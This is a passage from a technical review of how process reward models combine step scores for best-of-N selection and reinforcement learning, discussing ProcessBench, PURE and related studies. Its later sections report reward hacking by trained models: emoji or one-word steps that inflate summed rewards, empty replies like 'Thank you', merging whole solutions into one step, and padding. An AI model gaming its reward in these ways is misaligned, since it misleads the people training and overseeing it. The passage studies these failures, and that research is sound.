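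Using the minimum step score worked best for EurusPRM-Stage2, by up to 4.1 points over using the last step's score. This PRM derives its step scores from a model trained only on labels for whole solutions, so they may not behave like correctness scores or ordinary value scores.

The team also tested a rule that picks the solution with the highest share of correct steps, using prompted language models to mark each step right or wrong. On the 7B model's solutions, this rule reached 65.3% with QwQ-32B-Preview as the judge and 65.5% with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The same judges reached 67.6% and 66.6% when they compared whole solutions two at a time in a knockout tournament. Ties may partly explain the share rule's lower scores, because every solution with no steps marked wrong has a share of 1. On the 72B model's solutions, the tournament did better than the share rule with QwQ-32B-Preview but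 worse with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct.

### Minimum scores on the last step

For four of the PRMs, including Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B and both versions of EurusPRM, the lowest score in a solution fell on its final step more than 40% of the time. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues interpret this as a shift from judging the process to judging the outcome. They attribute this shift to developers optimizing PRMs for best-of-N selection, which rewards only correct final answers.

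The labels alone could produce the same pattern. A perfect value score for a wrong solution always reaches its minimum, 0, at the last step. If half the solutions were wrong, at least half of the minimum scores would fall on the last step, even if nobody had tuned the PRM for best-of-N selection.

Whatever the cause, the minimum and last-step rules give each of these solutions the same score. Any difference between the rules must come from the remaining solutions, which makes it harder to detect.

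### Are the differences larger than chance?

The averages in the Qwen comparison weight each benchmark equally, although some are small. Minerva Math has 272 problems, so one problem moves its score by 0.37 points. If only one of two rules picks a right answer on a tenth of the problems in each benchmark, the standard error of the gap between their averages is about 0.4 points. A gap below about 0.9 points could then easily be due to chance.

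In the table above, the best rule leads the runner-up by more than 0.9 points in 5 of 14 cases, all with the RLHFlow or Eurus PRMs. The 16-point gap on MMLU STEM is far too large to be due to chance. Most of the other differences give little reason to prefer one rule.

The choice of PRM matters more than the choice of rule. With the product rule and the 7B solver, the 11 PRMs had average accuracies ranging from 61.6% to 69.3%. For a typical PRM, the best and worst of the three rules differed by only about one percentage point. A majority vote among the eight answers, which needs no PRM, reached 66.2%. Only five of the 33 combinations of PRM and rule did better, all using PRMs that the Qwen team had trained on its filtered data.

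In *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) improved the judge and kept the minimum as the rule, following earlier work and the principle that a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link. Their PRM reads each solution once forwards and once with the steps in reverse order, then combines the two scores for each step. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised average best-of-N accuracy from 47.4% to 51.3%.

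One of their examples shows why a better rule can't replace a better judge. The task is to find a general formula for a sequence that is defined in the problem and starts 1, 3, 7, 15. The solution wrongly guesses 2n − 1 in its second step and then forces a proof by induction to fit that guess. The table gives the scores for the five steps and the result under each rule.

| PRM | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Mean | Last step |
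|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Both directions | 1.00, 0.31, 0.38, 0.01, 0.17 | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.17 |

At a cut-off of 0.5, every rule accepts the wrong solution with the first set of scores and rejects it with the second. Because scores in the second set take later steps into account, the wrong guess lowers the scores of four steps, and the product counts one error four times. These scores are also not probabilities conditional only on earlier steps, so the chain rule doesn't justify multiplying them.

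The solutions in all these comparisons came from models released in 2024 or earlier. Current reasoning models write much longer solutions and solve many more of the problems, so the rules could rank differently for them.

### Best-of-N accuracy and wrong verdicts

A PRM can do well in best-of-N selection while accepting most flawed reasoning, because the test checks only the final answer. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues examined 259 solutions to olympiad-level problems that had right answers but at least one wrong step. The Qwen PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels located the first error in 1.2% of them, while the one trained on human labels did so in 28.2%. In best-of-8 selection on the 7B model's solutions, the two are almost equal:

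| Rule | Monte Carlo labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Last step | 65.4% | 64.7% |
| Product | 64.3% | 64.9% |
| Minimum | 64.9% | 65.6% |

The rule even changes which PRM does better in this test. Under the last-step rule, the PRM that misses nearly all the errors comes out ahead.

Best-of-N accuracy also doesn't measure whether a rule rejects wrong solutions. On average, all eight of the 7B model's solutions were wrong for 25% of the problems. A rule that scored all eight below the cut-off would prevent eight false passes on each of these problems, but each problem would still count as a failure.

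Best-of-N accuracy can also hide false fails. Suppose a PRM gives perfect value scores, and the three steps of a correct solution score 0.3, 0.6 and 1. The product is 0.18, the minimum is 0.3 and the last step is 1. Every wrong solution scores 0 under all three rules, so each rule has perfect best-of-N accuracy whenever a correct candidate exists. But at a cut-off of 0.5, the product and the minimum would both reject the correct solution.

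## Do longer solutions make combined verdicts less reliable in practice?

Combined verdicts are often less reliable on longer solutions. But longer solutions also tend to come from harder problems, and most published experiments don't separate the effects of length and difficulty. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue most directly that length itself reduces reliability. They prove that the error of a step-combined score grows with the number of steps, and they compare step-based verifiers with verifiers that score the whole solution.

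### Four verifiers on the same questions

Lee and colleagues trained four kinds of verifier from the same base models. An ordinary ORM and an ordinary PRM output scores directly, and they combined the PRM's scores by taking the minimum. A generative ORM writes a check of the whole solution before giving its verdict. A generative PRM writes a verdict on each step, stops at the first step it judges wrong, and accepts the solution only if it finds none, which is an any-failure rule.

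The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a ten-choice test covering 14 subjects, including law, health and engineering. Five language models each wrote 16 solutions per question. The table shows best-of-16 accuracy, averaged over the five models.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote, no verifier | 59.1% |
| PRM, mean | 64.1% |
| PRM, last step | 64.5% |
| PRM, product | 65.2% |
| PRM, minimum | 65.4% |
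| Generative PRM | 65.5% |
| ORM | 65.6% |
| Generative ORM | 69.2% |

On these averages, the generative PRM matches the ordinary ORM and PRM, and it beats both on solutions from two of the five models, although the researchers conclude that it is not competitive. Judging whole solutions instead of steps gains only 0.2 points for the ordinary verifiers but 3.7 points for the generative ones. A general weakness of step-based scoring should have produced a clear gap for both kinds of verifier.

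### Why the error of a product can grow

The theorem concerns the product. Let uₜ be the true probability that step t is right, given that all the earlier steps are right, and let ûₜ be the PRM's score for that step. The log error of the score is

δₜ = log ûₜ − log uₜ

Because logarithms turn products into sums, the log error of the product over T steps is δ₁ + … + δ_T. The proof splits each δₜ into a systematic part and a random part, then drops the systematic parts, which can only add to the expected squared error. This leaves the variance of the summed random parts, which equals the sum of their variances plus twice the sum of the covariances between all pairs of steps.

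In the first version of the paper, Lee and colleagues assume that each variance is at least σ² and that the covariances add up to at least −γT. It follows that

expected squared log error of the product ≥ (σ² − 2γ)T

The bound rises with every step because σ² is also assumed to be greater than 2γ. If the random log errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.05, the product is typically off by a factor of about 1.28 after 25 steps and 1.65 after 100.

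The current version now only requires the variances to average σ². It assumes that errors more than k steps apart are uncorrelated and that closer pairs have a covariance of at least −ρ. The bound becomes (σ² − 2kρ)T.

For a verifier that gives the whole solution one score, the expected squared log error is at most τ² + β², where τ² limits the random part and β² measures the systematic part. This bound doesn't contain T, but only because the theorem assumes that τ² is the same at every length and treats β² as a constant. A verifier whose error grows with solution length would violate these assumptions. The contrast between the two kinds of verifier therefore results partly from what the theorem assumes.

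### Where the theorem applies

The theorem doesn't cover the minimum, which is the rule used for the ordinary PRM in the experiments. The log error of the lowest score, relative to the lowest true step probability, is at most the largest log error on any single step. If the log errors on 100 steps are independent and normal with standard deviation 0.05, the largest is typically about 0.14 in size, while their sum is typically about 0.5 in size. The minimum can still greatly overstate the probability that every step is right, because the lowest true step probability is only an upper bound on it.

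Errors can also cancel. Feng and colleagues' method multiplies ratios of successive value scores, so errors in intermediate values cancel and only those in the first and last values remain, however long the solution is. The requirement that σ² exceed 2γ excludes this case. Positive correlation between errors instead increases the variance of their sum. If a shared cause makes every pair of errors equally positively correlated, that variance eventually grows with T², and the theorem's bound is far too low.

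The theorem measures the variance for a given solution, but an ordinary PRM gives the same solution the same scores every time, so this variance is zero for a single trained model. The assumed σ² would have to come from differences between models trained with different random seeds or data. For one fixed PRM, all the error is in the systematic part that the proof drops. That part grows with length if the PRM's scores are consistently too low or consistently too high, but it can stay small if the PRM errs in both directions. The theorem fits the generative PRM better, because its written checks vary from one sample to the next.

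Even a large log error may leave a ranking unchanged. If a PRM lowers the log of every step score by 0.05, all 100-step candidates keep their order, but the error raises a 60-step candidate's score relative to theirs by a factor of 7.4. Random errors can change the order even among candidates of equal length. As with the mean, whether this gets worse in longer solutions depends on whether they also contain more bad steps.

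In the experiments, the product rule scored only 0.2 points lower than the minimum rule. The gap should have been larger if compounding errors were seriously distorting the ranking, but many of the solutions may have been too short to show the effect.

### What happened as solutions got longer

Lee and colleagues grouped the MMLU-Pro solutions into eight bins by number of steps, from 1–2 to 14–162, and measured F1 at a cut-off of 0.5. As the number of steps rose, the F1 of both PRMs fell considerably relative to the ORMs.

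The any-failure formula predicts this for a fixed cut-off on the minimum, since each extra step is another chance for a false alarm. This doesn't show that the step scores are less informative about long solutions. Setting a separate cut-off for each length, or computing AUROC within each bin, would show whether the cut-off is misplaced or the scores no longer separate good solutions from bad ones.

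The researchers also compared subjects by correlating, for each verifier, the average number of steps in a subject's solutions with the verifier's gain over majority voting on that subject. The intervals in the table were calculated for this report from the number of subjects, 14.

| Verifier | Correlation between length and gain | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| PRM | −0.058 | −0.57 to 0.49 |
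| Generative PRM | −0.608 | −0.86 to −0.11 |
| ORM | 0.316 | −0.26 to 0.73 |
| Generative ORM | 0.399 | −0.17 to 0.77 |

Only the generative PRM's correlation is clearly different from zero. The ordinary PRM, which the theorem also covers, shows almost no relationship.

Length also caused a problem for the generative PRM during training. The researchers had a language model write example checks and kept only those that agreed with the labels. The generative ORM's checks needed only one verdict to agree, while the generative PRM's needed every step verdict up to the first error to agree, which is less likely for long solutions. The filter kept 28.0% of solutions for the generative PRM and 51.1% for the generative ORM. In engineering, it kept only 13.5% for the generative PRM.

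The generative PRM's gains were smaller in subjects where this filter had distorted the range of solution lengths most, with a correlation of −0.625. With only 14 subjects, this is too close to the −0.608 correlation for length to tell which explanation is right. A looser filter raised the share of solutions kept to 45.5%, but best-of-16 accuracy on one model's solutions rose only from 64.3% to 64.8%. The looser filter hardly helped in engineering, where it kept 14.1% of solutions, so this test doesn't rule out the training data as the cause.

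Step judgments can still be useful for long solutions. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared training with and without step-wise rewards, and found that the rewards produced larger gains on benchmarks whose solutions had more steps. The correlation was 0.91, although its p-value of 0.012 implies only six benchmarks. The rewards guided training on individual steps, so the result doesn't show that a combined verdict stays reliable.

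### False fails on ProcessBench

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures false fails more directly. It contains 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, ranging from grade-school exercises in GSM8K to olympiad-level problems in OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. A judge must name the earliest wrong step or conclude that every step is right. Up to five experts labelled each solution, and the researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three experts agreed.

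Researchers usually test a PRM by taking the first step that scores below a cut-off as its prediction of the first error. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), for example, uses a cut-off of 0.5. If no step scores below the cut-off, the PRM has accepted the solution. This is the any-failure rule, so ProcessBench's "correct" column, which gives the share of error-free solutions that a judge accepts, is 1 minus the false-fail rate under the step standard.

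Zhang, Zheng and colleagues report these rates for two PRMs trained from the same 7-billion-parameter model. The PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels accepted 90.2% of error-free GSM8K solutions but only 28.0% of error-free OlympiadBench solutions. The one trained on human labels accepted 95.3% and 87.3%, respectively. The next table gives the corresponding false-fail rates and the step false-alarm rate that would produce each one if false alarms were independent and every solution had the average length.

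| Source | Average steps | False fails, Monte Carlo labels | Implied rate per step | False fails, human labels | Implied rate per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 5.1 | 9.8% | 2.0% | 4.7% | 0.9% |
| MATH | 6.0 | 34.2% | 6.7% | 9.9% | 1.7% |
| OlympiadBench | 8.7 | 72.0% | 13.6% | 12.7% | 1.5% |
| Omni-MATH | 7.4 | 58.1% | 11.1% | 13.7% | 2.0% |

Length explains little of the first PRM's decline. If its step false-alarm rate had stayed at 2.0%, it would have rejected about 16% of the error-free OlympiadBench solutions, not 72%. Longer solutions account for about 6 points of the 62-point rise in its rejection rate from GSM8K, and about 3 points of the 8-point rise for the PRM trained on human labels. The rest comes from more frequent false alarms per step, probably because the problems are harder. Monte Carlo labels make false alarms on hard problems especially likely, since a correct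 early step can receive a low score when the solver rarely finishes the problem.

Monte Carlo labels don't always have this effect. Another PRM in the comparison, trained on Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels, accepted 95.9% of error-free solutions on GSM8K and 93.8% on OlympiadBench. But it located the first error in only 7.4% of the faulty OlympiadBench solutions, so its false-fail rate may be low only because it rarely flags anything.

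Some prompted language models also rarely failed error-free solutions on the harder problems. OpenAI's o1-mini accepted 97.9% of error-free solutions on GSM8K and 95.6% on OlympiadBench, where it also located 80.2% of the errors. These models could read the whole solution before naming a step, so they may be less prone to separate false alarms on individual steps than a PRM that scores each step using only the text so far.

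Voting considerably helped one of the prompted models, QwQ-32B-Preview. With a single judgment, it rejected 68.1% of the error-free OlympiadBench solutions. When Zheng and colleagues took a majority vote over eight judgments, it rejected 45.4%, and the share of errors it located rose from 37.8% to 61.4%. The vote was on which step was the first wrong one, so false alarms scattered over different steps were less likely to win.

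### Why the "error" column is not a false-pass rate

In ProcessBench's "error" column, a faulty solution counts as a success only if the judge identifies the exact step the experts marked. A judge that flags an earlier or later step gets no credit, even though its combined verdict correctly rejects the solution. The false-pass rate is therefore at most 1 minus the score in this column, and it can be much lower.

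The PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels located 13.2% of the errors on OlympiadBench. That figure alone would allow a false-pass rate of up to 86.8%, but the PRM also rejected 72% of the error-free solutions. If it rejects faulty solutions at least as often, its false-pass rate is at most 28%. The benchmark's F1 score, the harmonic mean of the "error" and "correct" columns, therefore combines how often a model locates errors with how often it accepts error-free solutions.

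Locating the first error also becomes harder as the work gets longer, because the judge must pass every earlier step as well as flag the right one. When Fan and colleagues tested judges on longer agent runs, accuracy on individual steps fell by 3.8 to 13.5 points, and accuracy in locating the first error by 10.8 to 21.7 points. The drop in step accuracy suggests that the any-failure formula's assumption of a constant step error rate can be too optimistic for long work.

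### Changing length without changing correctness

In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of length by making individual steps wordier without changing their meaning. They duplicated text or had a language model expand the steps, and found that PRMs gave the longer versions higher scores.

A solution with more words can thus score higher, even though one with more steps is more likely to contain a false alarm. Studies that measure length in words could therefore reach the opposite conclusion about the same PRM from studies that count steps. A matching test for the number of steps would vary only the line breaks in a correct solution. This matters in practice because models divide their solutions into steps differently. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues found the models' divisions so inconsistent that they had a language model divide the solutions again before the experts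 began labelling.

### Right answers that contain a wrong step

Some false fails would remain even if the judge never made a mistake about a step. In ProcessBench, 521 solutions contain a wrong step but reach the right answer, which Lee and colleagues report as 15.3% of all cases. Half of the benchmark's solutions have wrong answers by design, so the share among solutions with right answers is double that, or 30.6%.

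Under the result standard, every one of these 521 solutions is good. A perfect step judge combined with the any-failure rule would reject them all, giving the following false-fail rates:

| Source | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.5% |
| MATH | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 51.8% |

A better step judge can therefore have a higher false-fail rate under the result standard. The Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter PRM located the error in 64.5% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that had right answers. Together with its false alarms on error-free solutions, this means it rejected at least 44% of all the solutions with right answers. A perfect judge would have rejected the 52% that contained errors.

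Lee and colleagues describe these cases as recoveries, in which the solver makes a mistake and later corrects it. Many may instead involve steps that lacked a necessary condition or justification, which the experts also marked as wrong. Such a gap can leave the answer unaffected even if the solver never notices it.

On these solutions, the PRMs had much lower F1 scores than the ORMs, and larger PRMs did worse than smaller ones. But all these solutions have right answers, so F1 depends only on how many the verifier accepts, and a verifier that accepted everything would score 100%. The ORMs had also learned to predict whether every step was right, not whether the answer was, so they should have rejected these solutions. Some of their advantage may therefore come from overlooking errors. They used the reasoning to some extent, because their scores dropped when the researchers replaced the steps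 before the last one with steps from other solutions.

The theorem excludes solutions that recover from a wrong step, because it assumes that a right final step implies that all earlier steps are right. The PRMs were trained on each solution only up to its first wrong step, so their training data contained no recoveries. The minimum rule also can't reward a recovery, since no later step can raise a low score. The last-step rule can, but a PRM trained without recoveries may not detect one. On MMLU-Pro, switching from the minimum to the last step lowered average accuracy from 65.4% to 64.5%.

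## What does each rule reward when models are selected or trained on it?

Every common combining rule rewards some features that raise a solution's score without making the solution better. Best-of-N selection favours candidates that happen to have these features. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to produce them, because it makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward.

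### Edits that raise the score

Suppose a solution has four steps scored 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, and the judge keeps the same scores for steps that an edit does not change.

| Version | Product | Geometric mean | Minimum | Mean | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.454 | 0.821 | 0.70 | 0.825 | 0.90 |
| Leaves out the 0.7 step | 0.648 | 0.865 | 0.80 | 0.867 | 0.90 |
| Merges the 0.8 and 0.7 steps into one scored 0.75 | 0.608 | 0.847 | 0.75 | 0.850 | 0.90 |
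| Adds four easy steps scored 0.95 before the end | 0.369 | 0.883 | 0.70 | 0.888 | 0.90 |
| Adds a last line, scored 0.99, that repeats the answer | 0.449 | 0.852 | 0.70 | 0.858 | 0.99 |

Removing any step that scores below 1 raises the product, even if the step is good. Removing the first step would raise the product to 0.504 but lower both means, because removing a step raises a mean only if the step scores below that mean.

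Merging two steps raises the product if the judge scores the merged step above the product of the separate scores, here 0.56. PRMs that prefer wordy steps may often score merged steps this way. In *CoLD*, Zheng and colleagues corrected a PRM's scores for this preference and used the minimum to choose among 16 solutions by Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The chosen solutions became 41% shorter on average, and accuracy rose from 57.9% to 61.5%.

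Padding can raise a bad solution's mean score above a cut-off. Four steps scored 0.9 and one scored 0.2 average 0.76, but adding five restatements scored 0.99 raises the average to 0.875.

Adding steps leaves the minimum unchanged only if the judge scores them all highly. Suppose a noisy judge gives each good step 0.9, but has an independent 5% chance of giving it 0.3 instead. The expected minimum is 0.66 for ten good steps and 0.52 for twenty, so this rule also favours shorter solutions. It gives no credit for correcting an error in any step but the lowest-scoring one. If the worst step scores 0.2, raising another from 0.3 to 0.9 doesn't change the verdict.

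The last-step rule does not reward sound reasoning in earlier steps, so it ranks a solution with step scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.95 above one that scores 0.9 at every step.

### What happens when a step goes missing

A real PRM rescores the shortened solution and may give lower scores to later steps that now lack support. In the example, deleting the 0.7 step raises the product unless rescoring cuts the product of the other three scores by at least 30%.

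In *StrictPRMBench*, Zheng tested how often such deletions change the selected solution. The test used fixed pools of 32 solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview to problems from GSM8K and MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Zheng deleted one necessary step from a solution, kept its final answer, and replaced another candidate in the pool with the shortened copy. Seven models scored the solutions, and each combining rule selected a winner from the same scores before and after the change.

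Selections changed more often under the product than under the geometric mean in all 14 combinations of scoring model and benchmark. The average difference was 9.65 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 8.46 to 10.86, and 11 of the 14 differences were significant after correction for multiple tests. The differences ranged from 0.7 points for the Qwen PRM on GSM8K to 26.7 points for a small InternLM2 model, also on GSM8K, so the average is a poor estimate for any one PRM.

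Some selections could have changed just because the shortened copy replaced the previous winner. Zheng repeated the analysis without those cases, which left 4,459 of 4,622 records. The difference was then 9.86 points, and every change was a switch to the solution with the missing step.

The product also changed its selection 10.1 points more often than the minimum and 12.7 points more often than the last step. The last-step result isn't evidence of better judgment, because removing an earlier step should rarely change the selection of a rule that ignores earlier steps.

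The scoring models were somewhat sensitive to missing steps. For every model and benchmark, deleting a necessary step raised the product less often than deleting a redundant one. Most of these comparisons used different questions for the two kinds of deletion, which may explain part of the gap.

The product and the geometric mean had nearly the same accuracy on unmodified pools scored by the Qwen PRM. Each selected a right answer on 447 of 500 GSM8K problems, and on MATH-500 the product selected 372 right answers and the geometric mean 369. They chose different solutions on 216 of the MATH-500 problems, but both solutions had the right answer in 149 of those cases. The 95% interval for the difference in accuracy on MATH-500 runs from 0.8 points in favour of the geometric mean to 2.0 points in favour of the product, so the study doesn't rule out a difference in accuracy between the two rules.

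Human judgments also suggest that the problem is much smaller in ordinary use. In 200 cases where the rules disagreed after a deletion, most raters preferred the geometric mean's choice in 113 and the product's in one, and neither choice had a majority in 84. In a separate set of 420 comparisons from untouched pools, most raters had no preference in 374.

Zheng lists other limits. All the solutions come from one model and cover only mathematics, and two of the seven scoring models are general reward models adapted to score steps. The public records don't include step scores for the edited solutions, so nobody can use them to test a new rule on the same deletions. Zheng also withdrew a claimed replication by three experts after finding that their completed workbooks were identical files. The study doesn't test whether a rule that resists deletions selects more right answers on new problems.

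### Why adding up step rewards fails in training

In standard reinforcement learning, the return for a step is the sum of the rewards from that step onward, usually with less weight on later rewards. Training makes a step more likely if its return is higher than expected. When a PRM supplies the rewards, even a useless step adds to the return if its score is positive. Without discounting, forty empty steps scored 0.13 each total 5.2, more than the 4.75 from five sound steps scored 0.95 each.

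Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, observed this behaviour in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Training with a reward for right answers alone raised its accuracy on competition problems from 24.9% to 30.6%. When they added PRM scores for each step, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the data. The model had learned to write many short steps, some containing only a word or an emoji, and one such solution earned a return of 146.42.

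Gao and colleagues tried two ways of limiting the return. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold from each score and caps the result at 0, so an extra step can lower the return but never raise it. Like the product, this favours shorter solutions. The second, Delta, gives each step its own score minus the next step's score. The later scores cancel, so a step's return from the PRM is its own score, however many steps follow. With both methods, accuracy reached 31.4%, less than a point above training on right answers alone.

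Dividing the total by the solution's length doesn't fully solve the problem. Gao and colleagues found that repeating the last sentence often enough could still raise this average above that of the correct solution. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, tested a reward that mixed the mean step score with the correctness of the answer. For all three models they trained, average accuracy over eight benchmarks was 1.4 to 3.1 points lower than with correctness alone.

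### Making the worst step set the return

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that the sum is the main reason models learn to exploit PRMs. Their method, PURE, trains a model to maximize the expected minimum of its step rewards. If step w has the lowest reward, the return for step t is

Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

Under the min rule, every step up to the worst one receives the worst step's reward, because the earlier steps led to it. Later steps receive nothing, since they can't change the minimum. For example, if the worst step is an error in step 3, steps 1 to 3 all receive step 3's reward and later steps receive nothing. As in PURE, bad steps can have negative rewards.

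| Step | Reward | Return under the sum | Return under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| 3 | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

Under the sum, the first two steps have positive returns even though the solution fails. In a real example from Cheng and colleagues, the first three steps were preliminary thinking and the next six were an attempted solution. The sum made the thinking steps more likely and the wrong solution steps less likely, so the model could learn to think about a problem without trying to solve it.

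Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in a blog post about PURE that they rejected the product because it approaches 0 over many steps and can't handle negative rewards. For example, two rewards of −0.5 would multiply to +0.25.

PURE approximates the minimum by a weighted sum, with weights proportional to exp(−rᵢ/T) and T set to 0.1. The approximation works well when one step is clearly bad, as in the table, where the third step has more than 99.9% of the weight. When the worst step is only mediocre, adding good steps still raises the score. A solution with one reward of 0.7 and ten of 1 gets 0.80, and one with a reward of 0.7 and a hundred of 1 gets 0.95.

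Cheng and colleagues trained three models on about 8,000 competition problems, using a PRM trained on Lightman and colleagues' human labels. They compared PRM rewards alone, right-answer rewards alone, and PRM rewards combined with right-answer rewards on a tenth of the problems. The table shows average accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | PRM only | Right answers only | PRM and some right answers |
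|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

Training with PRM rewards took about 30% as many updates as training on right answers alone to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500. With summed rewards, by contrast, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at update 25, and average accuracy had fallen to about 30% by update 80.

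The best figure, 53.3%, depends heavily on AMC23, a benchmark of only 40 problems. Without it, the three trained versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B score almost the same, averaging 45.4%, 45.3% and 46.0%. The combined reward still leads by about 2.5 points for the other two models. All these figures come from the best checkpoint saved during training, so they may be somewhat optimistic.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which studied criteria for judging answers rather than steps, also found that the combining rule affects how models exploit a reward. In training on medical questions, requiring groups of criteria to pass together made a collapse in answer quality less severe. Halving the permitted length or penalizing drift from the original model did not prevent the collapse.

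### How models exploit the minimum

Using the minimum delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. When Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on PRM rewards alone, the rewards jumped at update 270 while accuracy fell sharply. The model had learned to give empty or irrelevant responses, such as "Thank you."

They attribute this to the PRM, which reads from left to right and has no information about whether more steps follow. The rule also contributes, because adding a step can never raise an exact minimum. The safest strategy is therefore to write one harmless step and stop, unless something else rewards finishing the problem. A reward for correct answers does this, and training remained stable when about 800 of the 8,000 problems carried that reward.

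That remedy failed when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM rewards in the combined set-up. Training collapsed at update 365, after the model had begun to produce long, repetitive responses, some of which the answer checker marked as correct.

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, reran PURE's code with their own PRMs and three random seeds. With a PRM trained on human labels, all three models eventually gave empty or almost empty responses, even when correct answers earned a reward on a tenth of the problems. The PRM scored these responses at about 0.65. Adding the correct-answer reward made Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B collapse earlier. These results seriously challenge Cheng and colleagues' remedy, but the experiment isn't an exact replication because it used a different PRM.

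The same study shows that the judge matters as much as the rule. Gadetsky and colleagues also trained a PRM without human labels, using a language model's probabilities that each step is right. Both Qwen2.5-Math models completed training on this PRM's rewards with no sign of exploitation, but Qwen2.5-7B still learned to write one correct opening step and stop. When asked for the sum of the solutions to |2n − 7| = 3, it only stated the two cases to consider, and the PRM scored this response 0.99.

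When another PRM was trained on labels from the unsupervised one, the model learned to put its whole solution into one long step. This is the merging edit described at the start of the section, and it removes the step-by-step check the PRM was supposed to provide.

Agents can fail in the opposite way, by working too long. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained video-editing agents with rewards for both their process and their results. With a fixed weight on the process reward, 44.1% of attempts hit their limit before delivering a result, compared with 0.3% when only the result was rewarded. Reducing the process weight to zero partway through training lessened the problem.

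### Should correct steps share the blame for a later error?

PURE lowers the return of every step before the worst one, including correct steps. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, use a PRM only to find the first wrong step, defined as the first to score below 0.8, and reward part of the correct work before it. Of 3,000 wrong solutions, 88% had at least one correct step before the first error, and on average these steps made up 34% of the solution.

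To show that the correct part of a failed attempt is worth keeping, the researchers had a model continue from the correct part of its own failed attempts at problems from a 30-question competition. On eight problems where all 32 original attempts had failed, at least one continuation succeeded. But the comparison is uneven, because the model had 32 new tries for each partial solution and so could have made hundreds more attempts in total.

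Their method raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 1.9 points over training on right answers alone, but they didn't compare it with PURE. When they rewarded all the correct work before an error, the model split its solutions into many tiny steps, so that more of the text came before the first wrong step and earned reward. They reduced this splitting by ending the reward before the error, at a distance equal to the length of the question prompt.

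## Which rule works on agent trajectories and long transcripts?

No combining rule is best on all agent runs. In the most direct comparison, Naagarajan and Streif scored each run by its most abnormal step and by three alternatives. Scoring by the most abnormal step was best or tied for best on only 3 of 13 datasets. The step scores came from the agent's internal activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it processes text, rather than from a language model's judgments. Each score measured how far the activations before an action were from their average in successful runs. A high score means an unusual step, so taking the maximum here corresponds to taking the minimum when low scores mark bad steps.

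The table gives AUROC for ten of the datasets. In the customer-service tasks, an agent deals with simulated airline or retail customers. GSM8K and FinQA are arithmetic tasks, and FinQA's questions draw on financial reports.

| Task and agent | Runs | Last step | Mean | Mean of three highest | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline and retail, Llama-8B | 165 | 0.710 | 0.762 | 0.765 | **0.781** |
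| Retail only, Llama-8B | 115 | **0.482** | 0.440 | 0.413 | 0.473 |
| Airline, Llama-70B | 50 | 0.816 | 0.802 | **0.851** | 0.834 |
| Airline and retail, Llama-8B, open-weight model as customer | 150 | 0.596 | 0.651 | 0.725 | **0.810** |
| GSM8K, Llama-8B | 100 | 0.646 | 0.659 | **0.681** | 0.645 |
| GSM8K, Qwen-7B | 1,319 | 0.718 | **0.754** | 0.752 | 0.733 |
| GSM8K, Mistral-24B | 300 | **0.669** | 0.657 | 0.655 | 0.631 |
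| GSM8K, Qwen-32B | 300 | 0.656 | 0.840 | **0.853** | 0.809 |
| FinQA, Llama-8B | 191 | 0.758 | **0.766** | 0.765 | 0.726 |
| FinQA, Mistral-24B | 191 | 0.690 | 0.743 | 0.749 | **0.760** |

The maximum has its largest lead on one customer-service set, but it comes first on only one of the six arithmetic sets. Naagarajan and Streif suggest that a wrong arithmetic answer mildly disturbs several steps, so pooling the steps helps, while a failed agent run has one step that stands out, where the agent gives up. This fits the theory that pooling is better at detecting many small errors and the maximum is better at detecting one large error.

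Other results in the same paper cast doubt on the explanation for agents. If the explanation were right, the last step's score should do almost as well as the maximum, because the give-up step is usually the last step. It did much worse on the set where the maximum had its largest lead. In the 165-run set, the most abnormal step matched the step labelled decisive in only 53% of airline failures and 12% of retail failures.

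Transcript length may account for some of the maximum's success, because the highest of many scores tends to exceed the highest of a few. On a larger set of 660 customer-service runs, adjusting for length lowered the maximum's AUROC from 0.787 to 0.679. The comparison of rules does not adjust for length, and its largest gap depends on a set with only 13 successful runs.

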